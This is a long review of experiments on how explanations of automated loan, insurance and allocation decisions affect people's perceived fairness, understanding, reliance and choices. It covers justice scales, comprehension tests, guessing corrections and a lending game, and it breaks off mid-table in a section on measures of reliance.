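*‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) used items based on the justice scales to compare four styles of explanation: feature-based, counterfactual, case-based and demographic. A case-based explanation describes the most similar past customer, and a demographic one gives success rates for people of the same age, gender and so on. In one scenario, an insurer's system denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest tariff. In the case-based version, she learns about Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year. In the counterfactual version, she learns that she would have qualified if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night.

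Participants rated how far they agreed with the decision, whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair, and whether the person deserved the outcome. Binns and colleagues asked about agreement separately, and first, because people in early tests had used the justice items to say whether they agreed with the decision.

In the first online experiment, 325 people in five groups judged 12 cases each. Four groups each saw one style of explanation, and the fifth saw none. Style made little difference, except to ratings of the appropriateness of the factors and, just barely, the fairness of the process in loan cases (p = 0.046). In the second experiment, 65 people read about applicants whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. Style affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans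 and insurance, and of whether the outcome was deserved for loans. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently against counterfactual ones. Judging by the F statistics, style accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings of the fairness of the loan process in the first experiment and 8 percent in the second.

Seeing four styles side by side draws people's attention to the explanations themselves, while someone who reads 12 explanations in the same style probably pays more attention to the differences between applicants. Most refused applicants receive only one letter, so side-by-side comparisons probably exaggerate how much the style matters to them. Such comparisons are more realistic for people who apply to several lenders.

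However, the first experiment does not prove that style is irrelevant. By the formula used above for vignettes, 65 people per group gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The published tests also compare the four styles with one another rather than with the group that saw no explanation.

### Explanations, appeals and human oversight

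An overall fairness score can hide which part of a procedure people object to. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore measured informational, procedural and overall fairness separately. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied four things independently:

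- whether Kim received an explanation, which combined feature weights with counterfactuals
- whether a bank employee checked decisions when the system's confidence was low
- whether Kim could contest the decision, either by objecting and adding information or by asking for a new decision from a human
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

Explanations raised informational fairness and accounted for 22 percent of its variation, after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Being able to contest the decision raised procedural fairness and accounted for 14 percent of its variation. The two ways of contesting it had about the same effect. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. Yurrita and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found that the results were about seven times more likely if oversight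 had no effect than if it had one. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that human review closed the fairness gap between human and computer decisions. But the bank employee in Kim's case reviewed only uncertain decisions, and participants may have considered that too little oversight.

The large effects are partly to be expected, because some items nearly describe what the researchers varied. People who have just read an explanation are likely to agree more strongly that the bank gave thorough information. Likewise, the right to contest the decision had by far its largest effect on the item about whether decisions can be corrected, accounting for 46 percent of the variation. Ratings of Kim's voice in the process also rose, from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65 on a scale from −3 to 3, but stayed negative. An average of all seven procedural items would not show that participants thought Kim could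 appeal but still had little say.

Ratings of overall fairness were also more closely tied to procedural fairness than to informational fairness. Participants who rated procedural fairness one point higher tended to rate overall fairness 0.87 points higher, while an extra point for informational fairness went with an increase of only 0.27. These associations don't establish that changing one rating would change another, but they suggest that a bank could make its letters much more informative and still be rated as only slightly fairer overall if customers still dislike the procedure.

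### How the outcome colours the ratings

People tend to think better of a procedure when it gives them what they want. Esch, Werner and colleagues tested this with 929 people in Germany, who entered their preferences into a supposed AI system that allocated work tasks, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places. Each participant got their preferred option in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random. The researchers also varied the explanation. One group received none, another received a short list of the factors considered, and a third received a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

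The outcome best predicted ratings of procedural and distributive fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. For procedural fairness, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect has more than 150 digits, though this measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. There was strong evidence that the explanation had no overall effect on any of these ratings.

Explanations may still matter. Even the short explanation named only the factors that the system considered and didn't say why the participant had missed out. It resembles the abstract rules in Henning and Langenbach's letters, which raised fairness much less than reasons specific to the person's case. Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the analyst considers plausible beforehand, and very broad expectations favour a finding of no effect.

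The participants knew that they would not get a garden plot, but in the university experiment by Esch, Fares and colleagues, 329 students received real topics for their courses. Lecturers said that either they or an AI had allocated the topics, and told some courses that the process was fair. In fact, the same algorithm made every allocation. Neither statement affected perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage, but all four were strongly related to how favourable students found their topic. Students rated their topic after the allocation, so some of the relationship may run the other way, with students who were pleased with the process rating their topic more favourably.

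A change in the approval rate can mislead a bank that compares customer ratings before and after it introduces explanations. In an invented example, approved customers rate the procedure 4.2 out of 5 and refused customers rate it 2.6, with or without explanations. If the bank approves 50 percent of applicants before it introduces explanations and 70 percent afterwards, the average rating rises from 3.40 to 3.72.

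One solution is to hold the outcome constant. Binns and colleagues and Yurrita and colleagues did this by using only refusals, so their results apply only to refusals. Another is to randomise both the outcome and the explanation, which also shows whether explanations matter more after bad news. Adjusting statistically for how favourable people found the outcome is weaker, because the explanation may have influenced that rating too.

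### When acceptance is the wrong goal

Suppose the bank's system marks women down, and a well-written explanation makes women who are refused feel better about the decision. Their fairness ratings rise and fewer of them complain, so the explanation succeeds by the measures described so far, even though the discrimination continues.

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, found that people who were given more information about a loan system rated its informational fairness higher, and that people who rated it higher also found the system more trustworthy. Because all participants judged the same system, the experiment cannot show whether they would have trusted a discriminatory one just as much.

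*Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* (Schoeffer and Kuehl, 2021) proposes a stricter criterion, that an explanation is effective when it raises perceived fairness "if and only if" the system is fair. Testing it requires varying the system as well as the explanation. The simplest design has two systems, one fair and one unfair, each shown with and without an explanation. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how two explanations might perform in such a test.

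| System | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Unfair | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Explanation A meets the criterion because it raises the fair system's rating by 0.6 points and lowers the unfair system's by 0.8. Explanation B raises both ratings. In a study of the fair system alone, the two explanations would look equally good. Averaging the ratings of both systems would wrongly favor B, which raises the average by 0.55 points while A lowers it by 0.1. Groups without an explanation are also necessary, to show whether an explanation lowers the fair system's rating. If an explanation produced ratings of 2.8 for the fair system and 2.0 for the unfair one, people could tell the systems apart, but the fair system would have lost support it deserved.

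For their own version of the test, Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to train two systems on home loan data. The fair one would approve men and women at equal rates, and the unfair one would decide mostly by gender. They intended to compare the same four explanation styles as Binns and colleagues. Case-based explanations seem bound to fail the test, because the most similar past applicant is the same whichever system made the decision.

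Deciding which system counts as fair is hard because definitions of fairness conflict. Participants who reject the researcher's definition may give "wrong" ratings for good reasons, so Schoeffer and Kuehl wanted to check that participants shared it. A reader can also hardly detect equal approval rates from the explanation of one refusal, because they are a property of the whole system. A system that decides mostly by gender is easy to recognise as unfair, so a harder and more realistic test would use one that penalises part-time work, and thereby mostly women.

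Only a minority of experiments vary the quality of the system, and these tend to cover only part of the criterion. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues varied the fairness of a system that predicts reoffending, but measured perceived fairness with a single item. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared several types of algorithm for hiring and bail, and measured the justice dimensions separately. Participants considered decisions in both fields unfair on average, and explicit information about injustice in bail decisions lowered fairness ratings slightly further. A low rating may therefore reflect what people think of the courts, which is another reason to include a group that sees no explanation.

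*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) applied the idea to users' behaviour instead of decision subjects' ratings. In an experiment, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with advice from a biased AI system, or with the same kind of advice and a visual explanation of its bias. The explanation led to significantly fairer decisions than either alternative but made the platform significantly less usable, so a researcher who asked only about usability would have rejected it.

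### Felt fairness as a goal of its own

Some researchers would reply that it matters whether people feel fairly treated, even if that feeling is weak evidence of how good the system is. Research on courts and employers has long found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily and cooperate more when they consider the procedure fair. If a sound system seems arbitrary, people may refuse to use it or waste effort fighting correct decisions, so an explanation that prevents this does some good.

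But this argument holds only if the system is sound. If applicants comply with an unfair system, the bank benefits at their expense, so the argument from compliance still depends on Schoeffer and Kuehl's criterion.

Dignity is a better reason, because a person can deserve a respectful answer even when the refusal is correct. In interviews by Binns and colleagues, 19 people thought aloud about automated decisions. One called the system "rude", another felt there was no "sense of negotiation", and a third objected that a demographic explanation reduced a person to a percentage. Such complaints can be justified even if every prediction is accurate, so interpersonal fairness is worth measuring alongside the other dimensions. But a high rating does not prove that people were treated respectfully or that the system is fair.

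Researchers often leave out the interpersonal dimension of fairness. Binns and colleagues dropped items about it because participants found them hard to apply to a computer, and Yurrita and colleagues measured only informational, procedural and overall fairness. Esch, Fares and colleagues included it in their university experiment, and students who liked their topic also thought they had been treated with more respect.

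## Tests of whether people understand an explanation

Self-ratings of understanding take seconds to collect and work for any kind of explanation. Test questions take longer to write and answer, but they can reveal when people only think they understand.

### What a self-rating can show

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) examined whether a language model can make technical explanations easier to follow. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain predictions, including a ranking of the inputs to a credit risk model and a heatmap of a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside an interpretation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 out of 5 without the interpretation and 3.96 with it.

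The increase in ratings held for all seven charts and was about as large among the 75 participants who passed every attention check. An earlier study with 63 other people and an older language model found an increase of 0.43 points. But participants answered no questions about the models, so they may have felt better informed without being able to predict or check anything. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that plausible texts could create an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

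In the circuit board text, for example, participants read that yellow areas influenced the model's assessment most, which helps them interpret the chart. They also read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent, which is a reason to trust the heatmap but does not explain how the model works. Perceived understanding rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points. A placebo text of the same length, with general remarks about AI and quality control, would have shown how much of the increase came from the interpretation.

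*ContextualSHAP* (2025) also added generated text to feature-based charts and measured the result with self-ratings. It concludes that the combination "significantly enhanced user comprehension", but self-ratings cannot establish that. Truss and colleagues cite some objective evidence from a radiology study, in which explanations written by language models improved diagnostic accuracy. However, specialists can make better diagnoses because the advice is good, without understanding the system behind it.

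### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with zippers, can openers and other everyday things. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
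2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Two of their studies imply an effect of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). The overestimate was smaller for facts such as national capitals, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. The traditional explanation is that people recognise roughly what kind of mechanism something is and mistake this for knowledge of how its parts interact. Someone who knows that banks dislike missed payments may similarly believe she understands a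 bank's system until she has to say how much one missed payment counts.

Researchers can use the same method for loan decisions. Applicants rate their understanding, write down how the system got from their data to the refusal, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating is hard to interpret, however, because writing any explanation may be humbling. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper said they knew less about how snow forms. A control group that explains something unrelated would show whether this also happens with applicants. Marking the written accounts against the system's actual rules would help too, since the marks don't depend on applicants' confidence.

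The wording of the rating question matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people who ask how a Bluetooth speaker works usually want to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. Applicants who say they understand "how the system works" may likewise mean that they know how to apply.

The gap between confidence and knowledge also varies by topic. In the international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, more than 70 percent of participants initially said they could explain climate change, but only 41 percent identified the correct definition and explanation. For healthy nutrition, more than 70 percent said they could explain it and at least 63 percent identified the correct answers. Researchers therefore can't correct self-ratings by the same amount for every topic.

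### Twenty-four people affected by automated decisions

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, most of them job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people or care workers. Each had to vote on whether to adopt one system, either an algorithm developed to predict Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that detects falls. Before voting, they could question the interviewer about the system for half an hour.

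Only four of the 24 participants said at the start that they did not understand the system well, and only one said so after the explanations. But the reasons they gave for their ratings differed widely in detail. A counsellor said that the algorithm should help decide which support to offer a job-seeker, and wondered how its developers had built it. A retired participant justified a high rating by mentioning late-night television programmes about artificial intelligence. Others talked about digitisation or the job market in general.

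Most participants' ratings of their own understanding did not change, but four rose and six fell. One job-seeker remarked, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." People can have a similar realization when they try to explain how a zipper works. Without a test, however, we cannot tell whose ratings became more accurate. Nine participants became more confident in the decision, including some whose perceived understanding had not risen.

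Schmude and colleagues doubt that large standardised tests can capture understanding, because it involves so many mental processes. Their interviews support a narrower objection, that a test measures only what the researcher thought to ask about. Participants often wanted to know why an institution was introducing the system and whether they could correct its mistakes, but typical quizzes cover inputs and outputs. Researchers can solve this by choosing questions that match what people need to do with the explanation.

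### Four kinds of test question

Suppose the system that refused the roof loan calculates the risk of default, in percent, as follows:

risk = 0.5 + 2.5 × missed payments + 0.7 × loan in thousands of euros − 2 (if the applicant has been in her job for over five years)

It refuses everyone with a risk of 10 percent or more. The applicant asked for €15,000, had missed two payments and had been in her job for many years, so her risk was 0.5 + 5 + 10.5 − 2 = 14 percent. Researchers could test people's understanding of this system with questions like these:

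| Test | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual quiz | Which of these does the system consider: missed payments, age or marital status? | Missed payments |
| Forward simulation | Ms B started her job last year, has missed one payment and asks for €12,000. Will the system approve the loan? | No, her risk is 11.4 percent. |
| Counterfactual simulation | Which change would get Ms B the loan: borrowing €1,000 less, or having no missed payments? | No missed payments, which gives 8.9 percent. The smaller loan gives 10.7. |
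| Error spotting | Ms C has the same data as Ms B, but also €100,000 in savings, which the system ignores. Is its estimate for her too high, too low or about right? | Too high |

A factual quiz mainly tests whether people read and remembered the explanation. In forward simulation, people predict the system's output for a new case, so they also have to combine several facts. In counterfactual simulation, they predict which change would alter the output, which is closest to what a refused applicant needs to know. Spotting the system's errors is most relevant to the loan officer, who has to decide when to overrule it. People need to understand both lending and the system to do this, so a low score can result from not understanding either one.

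### Why the test needs new cases

A test of understanding must ask about cases that the explanation doesn't already answer and that people can't work out from common sense alone. Suppose a letter tells an applicant that the bank would have lent her €9,000. Asking her whether the bank would have lent her that amount tests only her reading. Asking about €8,000 is hardly better, since most people would guess that a smaller loan is easier to get.

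But the explanation must also contain enough information for people to work out the answer. If a letter mentions only the smaller loan, readers can't work out the effect of missed payments from it, so they may fail a question about missed payments because of what the letter omits. That omission is a flaw if the bank wants customers to understand the system in general, but not if it only wants to tell them how to get approved.

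*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) measured both how useful people thought explanations were and how well they did on matching tests. In its preliminary results, feature-based explanations gave people the impression that they knew how to change the outcome, but only counterfactuals and fully transparent models significantly improved their ability to do so. However, counterfactuals also made people worse at generalising to other cases. Researchers who test only one of these abilities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about counterfactuals, depending on which one they test.

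### Scoring and guessing

The simplest score is the number of correct answers, but on multiple-choice questions some of these will be lucky guesses. If each question has k options, R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, the usual correction is:

corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

Suppose an applicant answers 12 questions with three options each and gets eight right and four wrong. Her corrected score is 8 − 4/2 = 6, because someone who knows six answers and guesses the other six will on average guess two correctly, which gives eight right and four wrong.

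If everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change anyone's rank, but it changes how large the differences look. Someone with six right answers has a corrected score of 6 − 6 / 2 = 3, so the first applicant knows twice as much, not a third more. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which is often false because they can also rule out one option, rely on common sense or hold a mistaken belief that leads them to the wrong answer. A control group that takes the same test without the explanation provides a better baseline, because its scores reflect everything people can work out by themselves.

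When people predict a number, researchers usually score the prediction by how far it is from the system's output. Someone who expects a risk of 9 percent for Ms B is off by 2.4 percentage points.

### When scores and self-ratings diverge

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured understanding both ways. They asked 202 people online to study an algorithm that sorts applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, and analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considers. The other participants used one of four interfaces. The "white-box" interfaces showed how the weighted attributes added up to a decision, while the "black-box" ones showed only the attributes and the decision. Some interfaces were interactive,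 letting people change an applicant's data and watch the decision change, and the rest were static, with fixed profiles to browse.

The quiz had 12 questions, and participants could earn a bonus of up to $3 for correct answers. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, whether or not they had understood the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked how increasing each one would affect the decision. This removes the influence of prior beliefs, but some participants said the unnamed attributes made them trust the algorithm less.

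| What participants saw | Correct answers (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 |
| Black-box, static | 5.18 | 4.98 |
| White-box, static | 5.97 | 5.00 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.94 | 5.34 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.50 | 5.39 |

Showing the algorithm's inner workings added about one correct answer but had no significant effect on self-ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the charts made people aware of how complex the algorithm was. Interactivity added about two correct answers and raised self-ratings by about half a point, but people took almost five minutes longer. They describe all four interfaces as significantly better than the list, although the difference of 0.55 answers for the static black-box version was not significant. None of the interfaces changed people's trust in the algorithm.

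The control group's score is about what guessing would produce. If all the questions about changes to an application had two options, as the published example does, someone guessing would get around 4.5 right. Yet the control group rated its understanding at 4.70, above the middle of the scale. On the same assumption, the best group's 7.5 correct answers are about 40 percent of the way from the guessing score to a perfect score.

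Participants with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not answer more questions correctly. Those with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right but did not rate their understanding higher. A bank that compared self-ratings between groups of customers could therefore misjudge who needs more help.

The advantage of interactive interfaces is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report how long people spent using the interfaces to answer the questions, which suggests that people had access to them during the quiz. If so, people with an interactive version could enter a profile from a question and read off the decision. This is useful to an applicant, but it doesn't show that they understand the algorithm. Schmude and colleagues note that a later study by Bove and colleagues, on car insurance, failed to replicate the benefit of interactivity and found the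 opposite.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Its predictions were the same in all versions except for one unusual apartment, so almost any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

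The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the test statistic. Those who could see the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, and did worse than those who saw no formula. A formula seems to help only when it is short enough to use.

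To test whether people notice a model's errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels.

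One possible reason is that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. Another is that people who had correctly predicted the model's high estimate then stuck too closely to that number. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the prediction task. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model, so the prediction task cannot be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the difference essentially disappeared, which supports the distraction explanation.

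These results mean that a good score on forward simulation is no evidence that loan officers will catch mistakes, so researchers should test separately whether they do. It is safer to give the two tests to different people, because predicting the system's output may influence how they judge it afterwards. The results don't mean that banks should hide their formulas from loan officers.

### When a test stands in for the real task

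A proxy task is an artificial task that researchers use in place of the one they care about. Forward simulation is often a proxy because a loan officer, for example, has to decide on applications, not predict the system's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such a task leads to the same conclusions as real decisions.

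One study used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI's answers came with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised as an explanation. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the fat content, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation.

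| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Trust with similar meals (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient list (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

On the prediction task, people did equally well whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. When they judged the meals themselves, similar meals better helped them resist the AI's mistakes, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. Researchers could not have learned from the prediction scores or from these preferences which explanation protected people better.

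Buçinca and colleagues think the difference arises because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can judge a meal without reading it. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would, which is a drawback of using this method to evaluate explanations.

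The evidence is limited because it compares tasks across separate experiments, without randomly assigning people to tasks, and covers only two kinds of explanation and one topic. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The prediction task also shows that correcting for guessing can mislead. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted 75 percent of its answers correctly. Participants predicted only 64 percent. With two options, the corrected score is 28 percent, which suggests that they had learned something.

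A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers notice bad predictions should therefore have them decide on realistic applications, including some that the system gets wrong. Counterfactual simulation can come closer to the real task for refused applicants, because it has them work out what to change, as they must before they apply again.

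## Games in which participants act on an explained prediction

Misjudging a loan applicant costs a bank money, but participants who rate a system's trustworthiness lose nothing by answering carelessly or by saying what they think the researcher wants to hear. Economists therefore prefer to infer what people believe or want from choices that affect their pay. They call preferences inferred this way "revealed", as opposed to "stated".

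Researchers who know which decision would have earned the most can score participants' choices and tell whether an explanation improved them or only changed them. But choices reflect more than beliefs. For example, a participant who refuses to lend may distrust the borrower or may dislike taking risks.

### A lending game

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 people play an investment game online. An investor and a borrower each start with 10 monetary units. If the investor hands over her 10 units, the researchers double them, so the borrower holds 30. The borrower can then give back 10, which the researchers also double.

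| What happens | Investor earns | Borrower earns |
|---|---|---|
| The investor keeps her money | 10 | 10 |
| She invests and the borrower repays | 20 | 20 |
| She invests and the borrower does not repay | 0 | 30 |

Borrowers always earn more by not repaying, so only motives such as fairness or gratitude lead them to repay. If p is the probability that a borrower repays, investing earns 20p on average and keeping the money earns 10. An investor who cares only about expected earnings should therefore invest when p is above 0.5. A cautious investor whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her earnings would need p to be above √10 / √20, or about 0.71. An investor who also wants the borrower to do well might invest even when p is below 0.5.

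All participants played as investors. The borrowers were students who had taken part in an earlier study at a German university and had said what they would do if another player handed over money. Under this approach, called the strategy method, players state in advance what they will do in each possible situation. Investors don't have to wait for a live partner, and researchers can see whether borrowers who were turned down would have repaid, which a bank never learns about the applicants it refuses. However, people may be more generous when they imagine having the money than when they actually have it.

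Bauer and colleagues trained a model on 1,054 of these students and used another 50 as borrowers. The model predicted repayment from ten characteristics, including competitiveness, patience, agreeableness and whether the person had older siblings. Its predictions were correct about 70 percent of the time. Investors saw the same ten characteristics and knew that the model used no other information.

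As Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz describe in their *Supplementary material*, the game had five parts:

1. Investors made ten decisions without help.
2. They chose three characteristics to see and made one more decision.
3. They made 20 decisions with the model's predictions. For 301 of them, each prediction came with a feature-based explanation, in which green and red bars showed how strongly each characteristic counted for or against repayment. The other 306 saw only the predictions.
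4. They repeated the second part with a new borrower.
5. They decided again about the ten borrowers from the first part, without help and in a new order.

The published article describes three stages because it treats the second and fourth parts as additional checks. Investors saw the outcomes only at the end, so they couldn't learn from experience which borrowers repaid. They earned $5.52 on average, of which $1.52 depended on their decisions in the game. One randomly chosen round counted in each main part. Bauer and colleagues also paid some of the borrowers according to the results and told the investors this, so the investors' decisions could affect real people.

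### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Comparing investors' decisions before and after they received explanations would not be enough, because the predictions arrived at the same time and people may also have become tired or more practised. Bauer and colleagues therefore compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (later − earlier, with explanations) − (later − earlier, without explanations)

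The researchers compared how the weight investors gave each characteristic changed in the groups with and without explanations. The weight is how much a characteristic changed the probability of investing. For example, investors in the group without explanations were at first 3.9 percentage points less likely to invest when a borrower was one standard deviation more competitive, a weight of −3.9. Once they had the predictions, the weight was −2.0, a change of +1.9. In the group with explanations, it went from −3.5 to −9.6, a change of −6.1. The difference between the changes is −6.1 − 1.9 = −8.0 points. The full statistical model, which analyses all the decisions together, gives −8.4.

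In simplified form, the model is:

invest = β₁X + β₂(X × S) + β₃(X × E) + β₄(X × S × E) + other terms

X is the borrower's characteristic, S is 1 in the later stage and 0 in the first, and E is 1 for investors in the group with explanations. β₁ is the weight on X in the first stage for the group without explanations, β₂ is how much that weight changes in the later stage, and β₃ is any difference in the weight between the groups at the start. β₄ is the difference-in-differences, which is the change in the weight for the group with explanations minus the change for the group without.

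The method assumes that, without explanations, the weights would have changed equally in both groups. Bauer and colleagues checked that the two groups started with similar weights, but groups that start out alike can still change differently. Random assignment is a better reason to accept the assumption.

*Expl(AI)ned*, a 2021 working paper by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, reports that explanations made investors pay more attention to gender. In the later published article, they decline to interpret this result because only one group had given gender significant weight at the start. They may be too cautious, since the starting weights did not differ significantly between the groups, but the gender result is tentative at best.

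### Why decisions got worse

The table shows the published estimates for four characteristics, in percentage points per standard deviation. The starting weights are for the group that received explanations.

| Characteristic | Starting weight | Effect while investors saw explanations | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | −3.5 | −8.4 | −4.8 |
| Patience | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Agreeableness | 8.5 | −3.8 | −2.3 (not significant) |
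| Openness | 2.9 | −0.4 (not significant) | −3.1 |

Investors gave more weight to competitiveness and patience, the characteristics that mattered most in the explanations. While they could see the explanations, they also gave less weight to agreeableness, which hardly mattered in them.

Investors also gave less weight to the prediction. The fall was 5.2 percentage points per standard deviation in the working paper and 5.1 in the supplement to the published article. Because the prediction is either yes or no, its standard deviation is at most 0.5. Going from no to yes therefore covers at least two standard deviations, which makes the fall at least 10 points. In the working paper, investors overrode 22.6 percent of predictions without explanations and 27.8 percent with them. These figures contradict a sentence in the same paper, which says that explanations made people more likely to "rubberstamp"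 predictions.

In the working paper, Bauer and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that explanations can reduce blind reliance on a system. However, the published article also reports that investors with explanations made the more profitable choice in 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 63.1 percent for those who saw only predictions. The groups had been almost equal at the start, at 60.7 and 60.3 percent. Asking participants about trust would not have revealed the change, because both groups estimated the model's accuracy at about 71 percent.

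The losses came mainly from very competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, investors with explanations still refused to invest 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the other group. The investors with explanations apparently treated the long red bar for competitiveness as an extra reason for doubt, although the model had already taken competitiveness into account.

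Bauer and colleagues' figures imply that all the very competitive borrowers with favourable predictions repaid, so every refusal to lend to them was a mistake. But only 19 of the 50 borrowers were very competitive, and the model may have given many of them an unfavourable prediction. With a different set of borrowers, the same caution might have cost participants less.

Investors were also too cautious in general. Judging from the numbers of decisions in Bauer and colleagues' analyses, about 80 percent of the borrowers in the third part would have repaid, so someone who always invested would have done better than the model and earned about 16 units per round. Investors who saw only predictions earned roughly 14.3, and those who also saw explanations earned 13.8. The explanations didn't help investors avoid bad borrowers, since both groups turned down about 57 percent of those who would not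 have repaid, but they did lead investors to turn down more good ones.

### Lopsided changes in belief

Investors continued to give competitiveness and patience more weight after they stopped seeing explanations. The explanations had matched their existing belief that competitive people were less likely to repay and patient people more likely. But investors largely went back to relying on agreeableness, which they had considered the most important characteristic from the start. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that doesn't.

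The game alone is weak evidence for this interpretation. The later estimate for agreeableness is so uncertain that the whole reduction could have persisted. Openness also fits poorly, because it mattered little in the explanations and investors afterwards gave it almost no weight. The working paper suggests that people give up weak beliefs more easily than strong ones.

In a second, more direct test of the idea, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 real estate professionals how many euros a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to or subtracted from an apartment's price per square metre. Each then priced eight apartments without help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and feature-based explanations, and answered the first questions again. Their answers changed by an average of €299 in the group that saw explanations and by about €165 in each of the other two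 groups.

Every additional €100 in an explanation moved a professional's final belief by about €47 if they had initially expected an effect in the same direction, and by €30 if not. When they were confident in their beliefs, the figures were about €45 and €15, but when they were less confident, the difference was not significant. This is much better evidence of confirmation bias, because the researchers measured each person's beliefs instead of inferring them from investments.

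The professionals also applied what they had learned to a different market. At the end, each priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without help. For districts with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. Each average probably comes from fewer than 25 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A test that ends when the explanations are removed would miss such effects.

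### Four measures of reliance

Researchers measure reliance in several ways. Suppose a loan officer makes a first decision on each of 100 applications, sees the system's prediction and then makes a final decision. The system's predictions are right for 80 of them.

| What the officer does | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
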